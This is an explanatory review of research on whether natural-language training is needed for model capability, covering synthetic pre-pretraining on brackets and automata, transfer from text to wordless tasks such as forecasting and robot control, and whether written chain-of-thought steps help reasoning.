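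In *Logic Before Language* (2026), Cheng, Aletras and Valentino trained a network with 254 million parameters on derivations, then on about 100 billion tokens of text. The warm-up on derivations lowered perplexity by only 0.97%, the same as a warm-up on brackets. But on 17 tasks that test abilities such as word formation, string manipulation and reading comprehension, the model averaged 87.4%, against 80.3% after brackets and 77.3% with no warm-up. That gap is probably too large to be an accident of scoring, but the selection of tasks inflates it. They kept only tasks on which at least one of the models given a warm-up reached 80%, which excluded any task that only the baseline learned.

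### A better starting point for the baseline

These gains often depend on the random seed. Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar (2026), in *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining*, repeated the bracket experiment in six European languages, with two tokenizers and four kinds of bracket data, and ran each combination with three different seeds. Among their smallest models, 20 of the 48 combinations gained in every run, six lost in every run, and 22 gained in some runs and lost in others. Seven of the 20 consistent gains were in English, so the original English result holds up fairly well. In the other languages, a single run could easily have given the wrong sign for the effect.

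The most serious challenge came in October 2026, when Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues repeated one of Lee and colleagues' experiments in *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining*. In that experiment, a model with 400 million parameters trains on 164 million automaton tokens and then on about 9 billion tokens of web text. The gain was 5.4%, down from 8.6% in the original. Stern and colleagues attributed the difference to details of the model and data that Lee and colleagues had not specified.

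Stern and colleagues then changed one setting, the spread of the random numbers that fill the embedding table before training. The original code drew them with a standard deviation of 1, about fifty times the spread of the values in the network's other layers. Reducing it to 0.02 improved the baseline, which was not trained on automaton data, by 9.0%. The model with the automaton phase improved by less, and the two became indistinguishable.

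So a better random initialization could give the model everything that training on automata had. Lee and colleagues had considered this kind of explanation and outperformed one alternative initialization, which mimics simple statistics of the weights, but they did not vary the embedding scale. Stern and colleagues did not search for the best amount of automaton data under the new setting, so this experiment alone can't rule out a small remaining benefit from automata.

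Stern and colleagues also found that the comparison between automata and text probably put text at a disadvantage. Earlier studies restarted the learning-rate schedule and the optimizer, the procedure that turns errors into weight changes, between the warm-up and the main training. Restarting makes sense when the data switch from grids to English, but a developer has no reason to do it when a model trains on text throughout, and they found that it made the final loss worse. This may partly explain why 1.6 billion tokens of text did worse than 164 million tokens of automata.

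#### Extra training on top of text

Stern and colleagues next tested whether synthetic data help when the model gets the same amount of text with or without them. They used a network with 336 million parameters and chose the best initialization for each method. Both brackets and automata helped when the model had 50 million or 100 million tokens of text. This is close to the amount of language that a person may learn from, so the result supports the idea that meaningless structure can teach something useful to a learner with little text.

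With 1 billion tokens of text, the benefit disappeared under the initialization that worked best at that size but persisted under the two weaker ones. Someone who tested only the weaker two would have concluded, as earlier researchers did, that the benefit lasts.

#### The same compute, spent differently

Training on synthetic data also uses computation that a developer could have used to train on text. In the compute-matched experiments, Stern and colleagues fixed the total number of arithmetic operations and used a share of them for a first phase of training on synthetic data. The results below are in bits per byte, the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of unseen web text, so lower is better. In the "names and values" data, the model reads a name declared with a value and must recall the value when the name reappears.

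| First 5% of the compute | 1 × 10¹⁸ operations | 3 × 10¹⁸ | 9 × 10¹⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No separate phase | 0.9794 | 0.9234 | 0.8733 |
| Other web text | 0.9804 | 0.9238 | 0.8735 |
| Crossing brackets | 0.9828 | 0.9270 | 0.8763 |
| Automata | 0.9830 | 0.9272 | 0.8765 |
| Names and values | 0.9827 | 0.9265 | 0.8758 |
| Program code | 0.9822 | 0.9270 | 0.8753 |

The differences are small, but the baseline's scores can be used to judge them. Nine times as much compute lowered its loss by about 11%. At that rate, using 5% less compute should raise the loss by about 0.3%, to roughly 0.982 at the smallest budget. Training first on brackets or automata gave a slightly worse loss than that, so for predicting web text, the first phase was no more useful than skipping it.

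Synthetic data has the best chance of helping when text is scarce and the only alternative is to repeat it. Stern and colleagues limited training to 100 million distinct tokens of text and compared extra passes over them with using 1%, 5% or 10% of the compute on synthetic data. The extra passes gave better results in every comparison. They also tested the case where text is plentiful, training a network with 881 million parameters on 50 billion tokens, far more than is usual for its size. Replacing the first half billion tokens with synthetic data made from brackets or automata improved neither its loss nor its average score on 22 benchmarks.

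A few benchmark scores did rise at the smallest compute budget. One average rose from 0.088 to 0.108 when 5% of the compute was used for training on meaningless names and values. But an early phase of training on ordinary web text raised it to 0.106, so little of the gain is due to the names and values themselves.

#### Forgetting

One reason for these results may be that the model loses what it learned. Stern and colleagues kept testing it on brackets, automata and code after the switch to text, and its predictions on all three immediately began to get worse. When they instead mixed the same data into every batch, at 5% of the total, the model kept improving on all three. Its loss on text was slightly lower than with a separate phase, but the difference was not significant in every case.

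A model can forget a bracket language and still keep the circuits it built for it. Hu and colleagues found evidence for this by removing half of a trained network's attention heads and keeping those most useful for brackets. The remaining heads predicted text better than random selections of the same size. Stern and colleagues reply that their model's performance on code fell too, even though code contains many ordinary words in its comments and variable names, which the model continues to practice in text. They conclude that training on text gradually overwrites at least part of what the first phase taught. Both findings can be true, since neither experiment measures how much of the useful circuitry survives.

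### Benefits that survive scale

A month earlier, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) had reached a much more favorable conclusion in *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*. They trained models with 500 million to 7 billion parameters on up to 100 billion tokens and scored them on ten benchmarks of reading, science and common sense. The warm-up was 500 steps of training on crossing brackets, about a billion tokens.

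They trained models of three sizes on four mixtures of data. In nine of the 12 combinations, brackets raised the average score by at least 0.6 points, with an average gain of 1.6 across those nine. At 3 billion parameters, brackets still helped after 100 billion tokens of training, by 1.2 points on one mixture and 1.6 on another. On the first of these mixtures, a model with brackets scored higher after 63 billion tokens than one without them did after 84 billion. At 7 billion parameters, the gain averaged 0.6 points.

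Extra computation doesn't explain this, because Yamaguchi and colleagues also gave some models 500 extra steps on text, and those stayed close to the baseline. But this text phase included the restart that Stern and colleagues found harmful. Yamaguchi and colleagues also used a single initialization scheme and ran most configurations only once. They don't claim any improvement in loss, so their results don't directly contradict the compute-matched results on text prediction. The conflict is over benchmarks, where Stern and colleagues mostly found no gain, though their models had at most 881 million parameters. Repeating the 3-billion-parameter experiment with several initializations would do much to settle it. For now, a small benefit at scale seems plausible but not established.

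Yamaguchi and colleagues' most useful finding may be that training on brackets improved a model's ability to repeat a list of nouns from earlier in a passage more reliably than it improved grammar. Hu and colleagues had supposed that brackets prepare a model for grammar, and had tested this with pairs such as "Only Bill would ever complain" and "Even Bill would ever complain", in which a model should give the first, grammatical sentence a higher probability. In the larger study by Yamaguchi and colleagues, grammar scores moved up and down without a pattern, and rose reliably in only one of the 12 pairs.

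This fits the comparison among data types at 3 billion parameters. Warm-ups on crossing brackets and automata raised scores by an average of 1.3 and 1.2 points. Both require the model to find a particular earlier position, either an opening bracket or the same cell in the previous grid. Removing duplicates only requires a running record of what has appeared, and a warm-up on that task lowered scores by 7.2 points, although Jiang and colleagues had found it one of the best warm-ups for small models. Structure in general is clearly too broad an explanation for these results.

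The gain from brackets fell to only 0.2 points when the main training data contained only code and mathematics, with no web text. So whatever brackets contributed here added to what web text provides rather than replacing it.

### Program code

Code differs less from natural language than brackets do, because programmers write it for a purpose and it contains English comments and variable names. It is also consistent, built from reusable parts and less ambiguous than prose. *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) lists these properties as common explanations for why code might teach reasoning.

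Early results were encouraging. *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?* (2023) found that a model trained on text and code did better than models trained on text alone on most reasoning tasks, including many unrelated to programming. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) tested the order of training. A model trained on code and then mathematics solved 21.9% of GSM8K, against 20.5% for one trained only on the mathematics. Mixing the code and mathematics in one stage gave 17.6%. When the models could run Python to do the sums, the code-first model scored 17.4% and the mathematics-only model 11.4%, but this wider gap partly reflects the code-first model's ability to write Python.

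Adding code and replacing text with code are different experiments, and only the second tests whether code can stand in for text. *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (2024) therefore does both, adding code while keeping the amount of text fixed and replacing text with code while keeping the total amount of data fixed. The best-known study of replacement is by Aryabumi and colleagues. According to *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning* (2026), they found that high-quality synthetic code improved reasoning, but that performance on tasks requiring knowledge fell severely once code made up more than three quarters of the data. This is what one would expect if text supplies facts as well as practice, since code contains little information about subjects such as history.

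Newer work questions whether even the gains in reasoning come from code itself. *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning* repeats the earlier design with finer distinctions between types of data and disputes the consensus. It attributes the gains to material that lays out reasoning in a structured way, which includes some code and some prose. If this is right, the older experiments partly measured the effect of structured reasoning that happened to be in their code collections.

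The benefits are also uneven. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) compares models trained on mixtures with 25%, 35% and 45% code. Models trained on more code score lower on common sense about physical objects, perhaps because programs rarely describe them, but higher on questions about science and social situations. Some of the patterns change with model size, so a small experiment may mislead a developer who is planning a large model.

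Fully synthetic text corpora, such as the one that *It's All Training* (2026) derives from Wikipedia articles, replace human authors but not natural language.

### Scored on text

Most of these experiments measure success by how well a model predicts language, which favors language as training data. Much of predicting text depends on knowing facts, idioms and spelling. Practice with brackets won't help a model complete "The capital of Peru is". A model could become much better at inferring rules while its average loss on web text barely improved. Cheng and colleagues' results suggest this, since logic and brackets produced the same perplexity but differed by seven points on the task average.

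The opposite error is also possible. If a warm-up lowers the loss on text, the model may have learned English faster without getting better at anything else, which would be largely an interface gain. Benchmarks such as GSM8K don't remove the problem, because they are in English too. Synthetic data also made up only a small part of the training in these experiments, at most a tenth of the compute in Stern and colleagues' matched comparisons. Lee and colleagues hope eventually to train models almost entirely on such data and add a little text at the end for meaning, which would replace much more of the text than any of these experiments did.

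The compute-matched results are therefore strong evidence that training on meaningless data is a poor way to learn to predict text, but weak evidence about whether reasoning requires text. Jiang and colleagues' symbol-matching task avoids the bias, but its baseline had no earlier training. A fairer comparison would train one network on text and another on automata, with equal compute, and then give both the same wordless task. Researchers have studied the text half of this comparison more, by giving wordless tasks to networks already trained on text.

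## Does training on text help with tasks that contain no text?

On a task without words, any improvement that comes from training on text is a capability gain. The usual experiment starts with a trained language model and replaces its embedding and output tables with new layers suited to pixels, sensor readings or amino acids. Researchers then fine-tune some or all of the network on the new task and compare it with a copy that started from random weights, which shows whether the pretraining helped. To find out whether the pretraining had to be on text, they also need a copy pretrained on something else, which many experiments lack.

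### A frozen language model

Lu, Abbeel and colleagues ran the best-known experiment of this kind in *Pretrained Transformers As Universal Computation Engines* (2021). They froze the attention and feed-forward layers of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, so that further training could not change them. They trained only new input and output layers, the position embeddings, and the scale and offset that each layer applies when it normalizes its values. For a task with small photographs, this was less than 0.1% of the network. Only attention combines information from different positions, so any comparison between two patches of a photograph, or two amino acids in a protein, had to use connections that GPT-2 had learned from text.

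In the bit-memory task, the network receives five strings of 1,000 bits, then one of them again with about half its bits hidden, and must fill in the missing bits. In ListOps, it must evaluate nested expressions such as [MAX 4 3 [MIN 2 3] 1 0], whose answer is 4. In the protein task, it must assign a sequence of amino acids to one of 1,195 folds.

The frozen network did about as well as transformers that other researchers had trained entirely on the task. It scored 38.4% against their 38% on ListOps, and 12.7% against their 9% on proteins. Lu and colleagues also froze networks with other weights, and these controls make the result less striking.

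| Task | Text | Random weights | Random weights, text model's statistics | Bit memory | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit memory | 100% | 75.8% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ListOps | 38.4% | 34.3% | 37.4% | 35.4% | 37.4% |
| Handwritten digits | 98.0% | 91.7% | 97.2% | 97.8% | 97.8% |
| Small color photographs | 68.2% | 61.7% | 56.5% | 62.6% | 72.5% |
| Protein folds | 12.7% | 9.3% | 11.0% | 7.8% | 7.5% |

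Models with random weights reach between 73% and 94% of the text model's accuracy on these tasks. For the middle column, the researchers drew new random weights that matched the mean and spread of the text-trained weights in each layer. These weights contain nothing that GPT-2 learned about language, but they closed most of the gap on digits and ListOps. On photographs, pretraining on images worked better than pretraining on text. Pretraining on text had its clearest lead on proteins, but that was also the only task for which Lu and colleagues tuned the text model's training settings.

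Training the text model's feed-forward layers and last attention layer as well raised its accuracy on the photographs from 68.2% to 80.0%, so freezing them was not the best way to use the model. Accuracy fell to 32.9% when the whole model was trained, but the learning rate had not been adjusted for this, and training the attention layers sometimes made the run diverge. The drop is therefore weak evidence that a fully trained network would do worse.

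The more convincing evidence that GPT-2 learned something useful from text is that it learned some tasks faster and with fewer layers than a random network. With only the first two layers, it scored 36% on ListOps and the random network scored 16%, although with six layers the scores were 38% and 35%. It also needed about a third as many training steps as the random network on ListOps and a quarter as many on digits, but it was no faster on photographs and proteins.

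Fully trainable networks show a similar advantage. On 19 tasks that involve arithmetic, strings of symbols and regular expressions (formulas that describe a pattern of characters), pretrained language models clearly outperform comparable networks without pretraining. They also outperform smaller networks without pretraining, so overfitting by the larger networks does not fully explain the gap. The advantage persists when the pretraining data are program code or text from artificial languages that nobody speaks, so the meaning of English sentences is not essential to it.

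### Wikipedia and simulated robots

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns to act from a fixed record of earlier behavior, without trying anything out. A design called the Decision Transformer treats the record as a sequence to predict:

R₁, s₁, a₁, R₂, s₂, a₂, …

Here sₜ is the state at step t, such as the joint positions of a simulated robot, aₜ is the action taken, and Rₜ is the total reward from that step to the end of the episode. The network learns to predict each action from what came before it.

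*Can Wikipedia Help Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2022) found that pretraining a network on language gave consistent gains on simulated movement and Atari games. The pretrained network also learned three to six times as fast as an ordinary Decision Transformer. Since neither task has any connection with language, this looked like strong evidence that the network had learned a general skill from text.

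A year later, *Pre-training with Synthetic Data Helps Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) responded by replacing Wikipedia with data from a Markov chain of 100 symbols, in which the probabilities for the next symbol are set at random and depend only on the current symbol. Averaged over 12 sets of recorded movement, the score was 67.7 with no pretraining, 69.9 with Wikipedia and 73.6 with the Markov chain. Pretraining on the Markov chain took only 3% of the computation used for Wikipedia. Wikipedia lowered the score on four of the 12 sets. Letting each symbol depend on the previous two or five, to make the data a little more like language, didn't improve on the simple chain.

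Training on sequences in which every symbol is independent and equally likely also worked at least as well as training on Wikipedia. These sequences contain no pattern to learn, so the benefit must have come from a side effect of training, such as a change in the scale of the network's weights. Stern and colleagues similarly found that the benefit of training on automata disappeared once the baseline had better-scaled embeddings.

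### How much target data is text worth?

Program code is an intermediate case. Python has strict rules and runs on a computer, but it also contains English comments and names. In *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) used Python to measure how much less training data a model needs in one domain after pretraining in another.

They trained some models on Python alone and others on text first and then on Python. For each model that had seen text, they worked out how much more Python a model of the same size would have needed to reach the same loss without it. They call this amount the effective data transferred, and when Python is scarce it fits a simple formula:

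D_T = k (D_F)^α N^β

- D_T is the effective data transferred, in characters of Python.
- D_F is the amount of Python used for fine-tuning, also in characters.
- N is the number of parameters in the model, not counting its embeddings.
- k, α and β are constants fitted to the experiments. For text to Python, k = 19,000, α = 0.18 and β = 0.38.

Take a model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python, which is a few thousand lines. Then (D_F)^α is about 9.7 and N^β is about 774, so

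D_T ≈ 19,000 × 9.7 × 774 ≈ 142 million characters

Pretraining on text was equivalent to about 475 times the Python data the model received. The fit behind this estimate is rough, since Hernandez and colleagues read a factor of about 1,000 from their plot of the same case.

With ten times as much Python, 3 million characters, D_T rises only to about 215 million, because 10 to the power 0.18 is about 1.5. The multiplier falls from 475 to 72. In general it is

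D_T / D_F = k N^β / (D_F)^(1−α)

and since α is less than 1, it always shrinks as the target data grow. A likely reason is that text and Python teach some of the same things, for example that brackets close and that a name mentioned once will probably come up again. A model with plenty of Python would learn these from the Python anyway, so it gains less from having met them before.

Pretraining on text can hurt performance when there is enough Python to train on. Small models pretrained on text never caught up with models trained only on Python, even with ten or a hundred times as much Python as a model of that size could make good use of. Hernandez and colleagues call this ossification. They suggest that the pretrained weights had become a bad starting point, although better training settings might have fixed the problem.

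Web text contains some Python, which could have inflated the result. Before any fine-tuning, the larger models performed as if stray Python made up about 0.3% of their training text. Hernandez and colleagues therefore added a known 0.3% of Python. If stray code had been the whole explanation, the effective data would have doubled, but it grew by a factor of 4.5. They conclude that most of the effect is real transfer from text.

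The formula compares pretraining on text with no pretraining at all, so it can't show that text is special. Hernandez and colleagues also tried an equal mix of text and code in other programming languages, for which k = 210,000 and α = 0.096. In the example above, that mix is worth about 546 million characters, nearly four times as much as text alone. They didn't test meaningless data, and they studied only one target. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) measures transfer to several datasets, but these are language datasets too.

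### Forecasting

Electricity demand and exchange rates can be recorded as sequences of numbers, and predicting the next number resembles predicting the next word, so researchers have built forecasting systems around language models. A small input layer converts stretches of the series into vectors, the language model processes them, and an output layer turns the result into a forecast.

Tan, Merrill and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?*, took three popular systems of this kind and changed each in three ways:

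- They removed the language model and connected the input layer directly to the output layer.
- They replaced the language model with a single attention layer with random starting weights.
- They replaced it with a single transformer block, which has both an attention and a feed-forward layer, again with random starting weights.

They then trained each version on 13 datasets and measured the error in two ways, which gives 26 comparisons for each system. At least one of the simpler versions beat the original in all 26 comparisons for the first system, 22 for the second and 19 for the third. This count favors the simpler versions, since only one of the three has to win. But even a tie would count against using the language models, because they take much longer to train. The largest system had 6.6 billion parameters and trained for 3,003 minutes on weather data, while its replacements took about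 two minutes.

Removing a language model removes its depth, size and pretraining together, so we can't tell from these ablations which of them was useless. Tan and colleagues therefore ran another test on one of the systems, keeping the whole network but replacing its pretrained weights with random ones. Across eight datasets and two measures of error, the randomly initialized network had the lowest error eight times when trained. The pretrained network had the lowest error three times when fine-tuned and five times when frozen. Frozen random weights never had the lowest error. This fits the results from GPT-2 on images and proteins, where text-trained weights did better than random ones when both were frozen.

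#### An insensitive test

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokenizer Bias to Backbone Capability*, object that these datasets are too small to show what a language model can do. They compared three frozen networks with the same architecture: one with GPT-2's weights, one with weights that passed its input through almost unchanged, and one pretrained on a large collection of time series. After they trained new input and output layers on each small dataset, all three did about equally well, because those layers had learned the dataset by themselves. Even pretraining on time series gave no visible advantage, so the test could hardly have detected a benefit from text.

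For a fairer test, they trained the input and output layers on about 100 million samples from many sources, then measured the error on datasets that were not used in training.

| Unseen dataset | Pass-through network | Text-trained network | Network trained on time series | Everything trained on time series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power transformer 1, hourly | 0.802 | 0.476 | 0.427 | 0.417 |
| Power transformer 2, hourly | 0.381 | 0.273 | 0.291 | 0.269 |
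| Road traffic | 1.508 | 0.639 | 0.577 | 0.508 |
| Electricity use | 0.921 | 0.263 | 0.232 | 0.198 |
| Exchange rates | 0.553 | 0.131 | 0.128 | 0.119 |

The frozen text model is far better than the pass-through network and usually somewhat worse than a network trained on time series. Zhang and colleagues estimate that its text training helps as much as 15 to 50 million time-series samples, which they consider small for such a large network. The advantage disappeared with enough data. When they trained GPT-2's layers on the full collection, starting from text-trained weights gave about the same result as starting from random weights. Larger language models didn't help, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was slightly worse than GPT-2 on most datasets.

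The pass-through network is a weak control, though. It does almost no processing, so a network pretrained on meaningless symbols might also have beaten it. Zhang and colleagues show that GPT-2's layers do something useful with numbers, but not that pretraining on text was necessary for this.

#### A larger test

The strongest case for language models in forecasting is *Rethinking the Role of LLMs in Time Series Forecasting* (Qiu, Tong and colleagues, 2026). The study used 8 billion observations, training on 55 datasets together and holding out seven others. When the whole network was trained, starting from GPT-2's weights gave a lower error than starting from random weights on seven of ten familiar datasets and five of the seven unseen ones. The benefit was largest for series whose behavior changes over time, such as exchange rates, where the error was 0.384 with pretraining and 0.517 without.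 On steadier series such as road traffic, random weights did slightly better.

They also report that pretrained weights beat random ones on all 17 datasets when both were frozen. That comparison is less informative, because putting the frozen random network between the input and output layers gave worse results than leaving it out. Almost any sensible weights would have been an improvement.

In Qiu and colleagues' systems, each series comes with a text prompt that gives the dataset's name, some background and a few statistics. A network with random weights has to learn to read these prompts during training, while GPT-2 already can. Leaving the prompts out made forecasts noticeably worse, especially on unseen datasets. Some of the gain from pretraining therefore comes from being able to read the prompts rather than from better forecasting ability, and the experiments don't show how much.

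In *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, a survey of forecasting systems, Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) conclude that current evidence doesn't establish that language models extrapolate plain sequences of numbers more accurately than specialized models do. They expect language to be most valuable when the relevant information is in news, company filings or policy announcements and has not yet affected the numbers.

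### Robot control

The largest gains come from robotics, where the controls are also the least specific. Many robot systems start from a vision-language model, which developers have trained on images and text together, and then learn to produce movements from demonstrations. Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking VLM Representation for VLA Initialization*, compared this with training the same design from scratch. These are the success rates on three simulated benchmarks, using a simple network to turn the model's output into movements:

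| Benchmark | From scratch | Vision-language model |
|---|---|---|
| Long tabletop tasks with one arm | 66.6% | 92.4% |
| Simulation of a real robot arm | 19.4% | 45.8% |
| Household tasks with a humanoid robot | 20.3% | 49.5% |

The gaps were slightly smaller with a more powerful network for producing the movements, but they still exceeded 20 percentage points on every benchmark. A difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance in training.

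The benefit of pretraining may have little to do with text, however. The network trained from scratch has seen neither text nor images, so it has to learn to recognize a carrot or a drawer from robot demonstrations alone. It also has to learn some English, because it receives its task as a written instruction. The comparison therefore doesn't separate any general skill that text might provide from the benefits of having seen images and being able to read instructions. Jang's robot, which took its tasks as sentence embeddings, raised a similar problem.

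Some evidence suggests that vision accounts for much of what these robots do. In *LA4VLA*, Lin, Du and colleagues (2026) trained a robot model to move in the direction given by an instruction. It moved the right way in 98% of trials with the matching camera image and in 63% without an image, where chance is 50%. With an image from a trial in the opposite direction, it followed the instruction only 35% of the time. The model had apparently learned to read the direction from the scene and mostly ignored the words.

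Getting better at answering questions in words did not reliably help a model move a robot. Lin, Huang and colleagues gave their vision-language model extra training on questions about planning and reasoning for robots. Its success rate rose by 2.8 points on the tabletop tasks and fell by 8.0 in a simulation of a real arm. To isolate the contribution of text, researchers would have to compare a model pretrained on images alone with one pretrained on images and text, giving both their goals as pictures.

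### Seeing without images

Text could also teach a model about the visual world directly, because people write a lot about how things look and where they are. *Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025) finds that models trained only on text acquire "visual priors", meaning knowledge and habits that help once a developer connects the models to images. One sign is that these models can describe visual concepts in program code. They also adapt to vision with relatively little further training.

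The study separates these priors into a perceptual part and a reasoning part. It recommends pretraining on a balance of text about reasoning and text that describes how things look, and reports that models trained this way perform better once they work with images. If the kind of text matters in this way, text contributes more than a convenient starting point for the weights.

Many visual benchmarks ask their questions in words, so a model can answer "yellow" to "What color is the banana?" without looking at the image. The study uses what it calls blind visual instruction tuning to show how models can "hack" visual tasks with language. A higher score on these benchmarks may therefore reflect general knowledge or practice with questions rather than better vision. Lu and colleagues' photograph task is a cleaner test because the network receives only pixels and sorts them into one of ten categories.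 Training on text raised the score on that task by 6.5 points over random weights, and training on images raised it by 10.8.

### Meaning, structure or a better start

Numendil (2022) suggests in the forum post *Transformer language models are doing something more general* that well-trained transformers all end up in the same small region of possible weights, whatever their task. On this view, most of a training run is spent reaching that region, and only a little on the task itself. If this is right, text is useful mainly because there is so much of it. One reader replied that the more specific a property is to language, the less likely it is to help in other domains.

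The post is openly speculative, but some of the controls are relevant to its idea. The simplest version of the idea is that pretraining only gives the weights a better scale. Lu and colleagues tested this with random weights that had GPT-2's statistics. These weights recovered the full benefit of text on bit memory, 87% of it on digits, 76% on ListOps and half on proteins. On photographs they did worse than ordinary random weights. So scale explains a large part of the transfer to simple tasks, but the arrangement of the weights matters too.

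Training on text could help with these tasks by giving the model general structure, such as circuits for finding an earlier symbol or keeping track of nesting. If so, code and artificial languages should work about as well as English, and random symbols should not. The 19 tasks with strings and numbers fit this prediction, as does GPT-2's advantage on ListOps with only two layers. Offline reinforcement learning doesn't, because random symbols were enough there.

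Meaning has clear effects mainly where a task includes words. In *LIFT*, Dinh, Zeng and colleagues (2022) turned rows of data into sentences and fine-tuned language models to complete them. A sentence about a flower could either name the measurements, such as "sepal length" and "petal width", or call them x1 and x2. With the same numbers, accuracy was higher when the real names were used, especially when common knowledge could help to interpret them. The names let the model use knowledge from text it had read, which is more than an ability to follow the request but would not show up in a test without words. The visual priors are the best candidate for meaning that carries over to a wordless task, but the evidence for them still comes largely from tasks that include words.

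All three explanations predict that pretraining helps most when the new task offers little data, as happened with Python and with forecasting. They differ on whether pretraining on other data would help as much, which researchers have rarely tested. When they have, text was seldom necessary. The experiments on tasks without text therefore support a modest capability gain from pretraining, but provide only weak evidence that the gain depends on natural language.

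Most of the controlled experiments used GPT-2, which is tiny by current standards, and larger models may carry over more from their training on text to other tasks. The experiments also required the model to answer immediately with a category, a number or a movement. It could use the changes that training on text had made to its weights, but it couldn't write out a plan, check a step or correct a mistake first.

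## Does writing out reasoning in words make a model more capable?

A model that writes out its reasoning before it answers runs its network many more times and also puts its intermediate results into words. Either could explain why a chain of thought improves answers in mathematics and logic. Any kind of intermediate output could provide the extra computation, so the improvement is due to natural language only if the words themselves contribute something beyond that computation.

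### More passes through the network

A transformer has a fixed number of layers and runs through them once for each token it produces. Information moves only upward through the layers, so lower layers can't use a result that first appears near the top. Attention doesn't remove this limit, because a layer can read from other positions only what the layers below it computed there.

Suppose the input lists six arrows, A→D, B→F, C→A, D→B, E→C and F→E, and asks where someone ends up after starting at A and following five of them. Suppose also that the network has enough layers to follow two arrows in one pass.

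| Pass | Arrows followed | Token written |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A → D → B | B |
| 2 | B → F → E | E |
| 3 | E → C | C (the answer) |

If the network had to answer after one pass, it would get only as far as B and have to guess the rest. Writing "B" feeds a result from the top of the network back in at the bottom, where every layer can work on it again. A network with L layers that writes N tokens before its answer can therefore run up to L × (N + 1) layers in sequence. With 30 layers and 100 tokens, that is 3,030 layers instead of 30.

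Some problems need fewer layers than they seem to. A network could join neighboring arrows into two-arrow jumps, all in parallel, then join those into four-arrow jumps, doubling the distance covered each round. But a long enough chain will still need more layers than a network of fixed depth has.

The arrow problem needs written symbols but no English. Other kinds of intermediate output supply some of the same ingredients, which makes it possible to test them separately:

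| Output before the answer | Extra positions to compute in | Results return to the first layer | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | No |
| A row of dots | Yes | No | No |
| Vectors fed back into the network | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bare arithmetic | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sentences | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Steps without words

Fan, Svete and Lee compared several of these options in one model, a 3-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama (*Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers*, 2026). They fine-tuned it on 385,000 school math problems and tested it on GSM8K. Their system, LOTUS, places 150 blank positions between the question and the answer. The network processes these positions several times, adding the output vectors of each pass to the input of the next, and writes nothing until it answers.

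| Before answering | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 38.3% |
| Six loops, trained only on final answers | 63.3% |
| Six loops, also trained to match written steps | 70.0% |
| Written steps | 71.5% |

Loops trained only on final answers recovered three quarters of the gain from written steps. With the same 150 positions and training on written steps, scores rose from 52.6% with four loops to 68.1% with five and 70.0% with six. Models trained with two or three loops did worse than a model that answered immediately, so extra positions alone were not enough.

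The written steps in this comparison were arithmetic expressions such as "20 + 15 + 30 = 65", not sentences. When Fan and colleagues trained the model on full sentences instead, it solved 68.4% of the problems. In *Training Continuous Chain of Thought Models*, Yerram, He and Choi (2026) found a larger gap with a 1-billion-parameter Llama, which solved 61.9% with bare arithmetic and 53.7% with sentences. So the words around the sums didn't help, and they may have hurt by giving the model more text in which to make a mistake.

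This is strong evidence that reasoning steps can help even when they aren't written in words, but school arithmetic is an easy case because an equation captures nearly everything that matters in each step. A legal argument or a medical diagnosis has no equally compact form. The models also had to understand English to read the problems.

### Dots, wrong steps and missing steps

Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes several experiments that leave a model's written steps in place but remove their meaning. In 2024, a New York University team including Jacob Pfau and William Merrill showed that strings of dots could, under the right conditions, replace a readable chain of thought. Each dot gives the network another position to compute in, so dots can help when a problem divides into parts that the network can handle at the same time. However, a dot can't carry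 a result such as "B" back to the first layer.

In 2025, Subbarao Kambhampati's laboratory at Arizona State University replaced a model's correct steps with incorrect or irrelevant ones, and the model did no worse on a formal reasoning task. Kambhampati suspects that intermediate text works like mumbling to jog one's memory. Related words could make useful material from training easier to retrieve, even if they are false or don't form a valid argument.

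Weiyan Shi and colleagues studied open reasoning models and found that 30% to 60% of the written steps had almost no effect on the answers to benchmark math questions. Removing half of the steps barely lowered performance. The model may still have needed to write those steps, because a step that checks a correct result changes nothing but would have mattered if the result had been wrong.

In other experiments, models do depend on what they write. Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?*, added heavy random noise to the last reasoning token before the answer, and accuracy fell almost to zero. Yerram and colleagues gave their models part of a correct solution to finish, and the more they gave, the more often the final answer was right. Both groups used small models on short problems, where an intermediate number often leads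 directly to the answer.

The content of written steps matters for some tasks and models but not for others. Quanta Magazine reports that researchers caution that negative results from small open models may not apply to the latest commercial ones. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI attributes one well-known set of failures, reported by Apple in 2025, to a training quirk that newer models don't have.

### Informal thoughts in formal proofs

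Researchers can use formal mathematics to test whether reasoning in words helps a model when nobody needs to read the words. In Lean, a programming language for proofs, a proof is a series of commands called tactics. Each tactic changes what remains to be proved, and Lean accepts the proof only if every step is valid. Since the problem and the answer are both in Lean, any improvement from thinking in English is a gain in capability.

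In *Lean-STaR*, Lin, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write an informal thought before each tactic, such as "this is a product of two consecutive numbers, so consider the even and odd cases separately." Human-written Lean proofs rarely include such thoughts, so the researchers gave GPT-4o the current goal and the correct next tactic and had it write a thought that could lead from one to the other. They trained the model on 140,000 of these examples, had it attempt proofs, and then trained it further on the attempts that Lean accepted.

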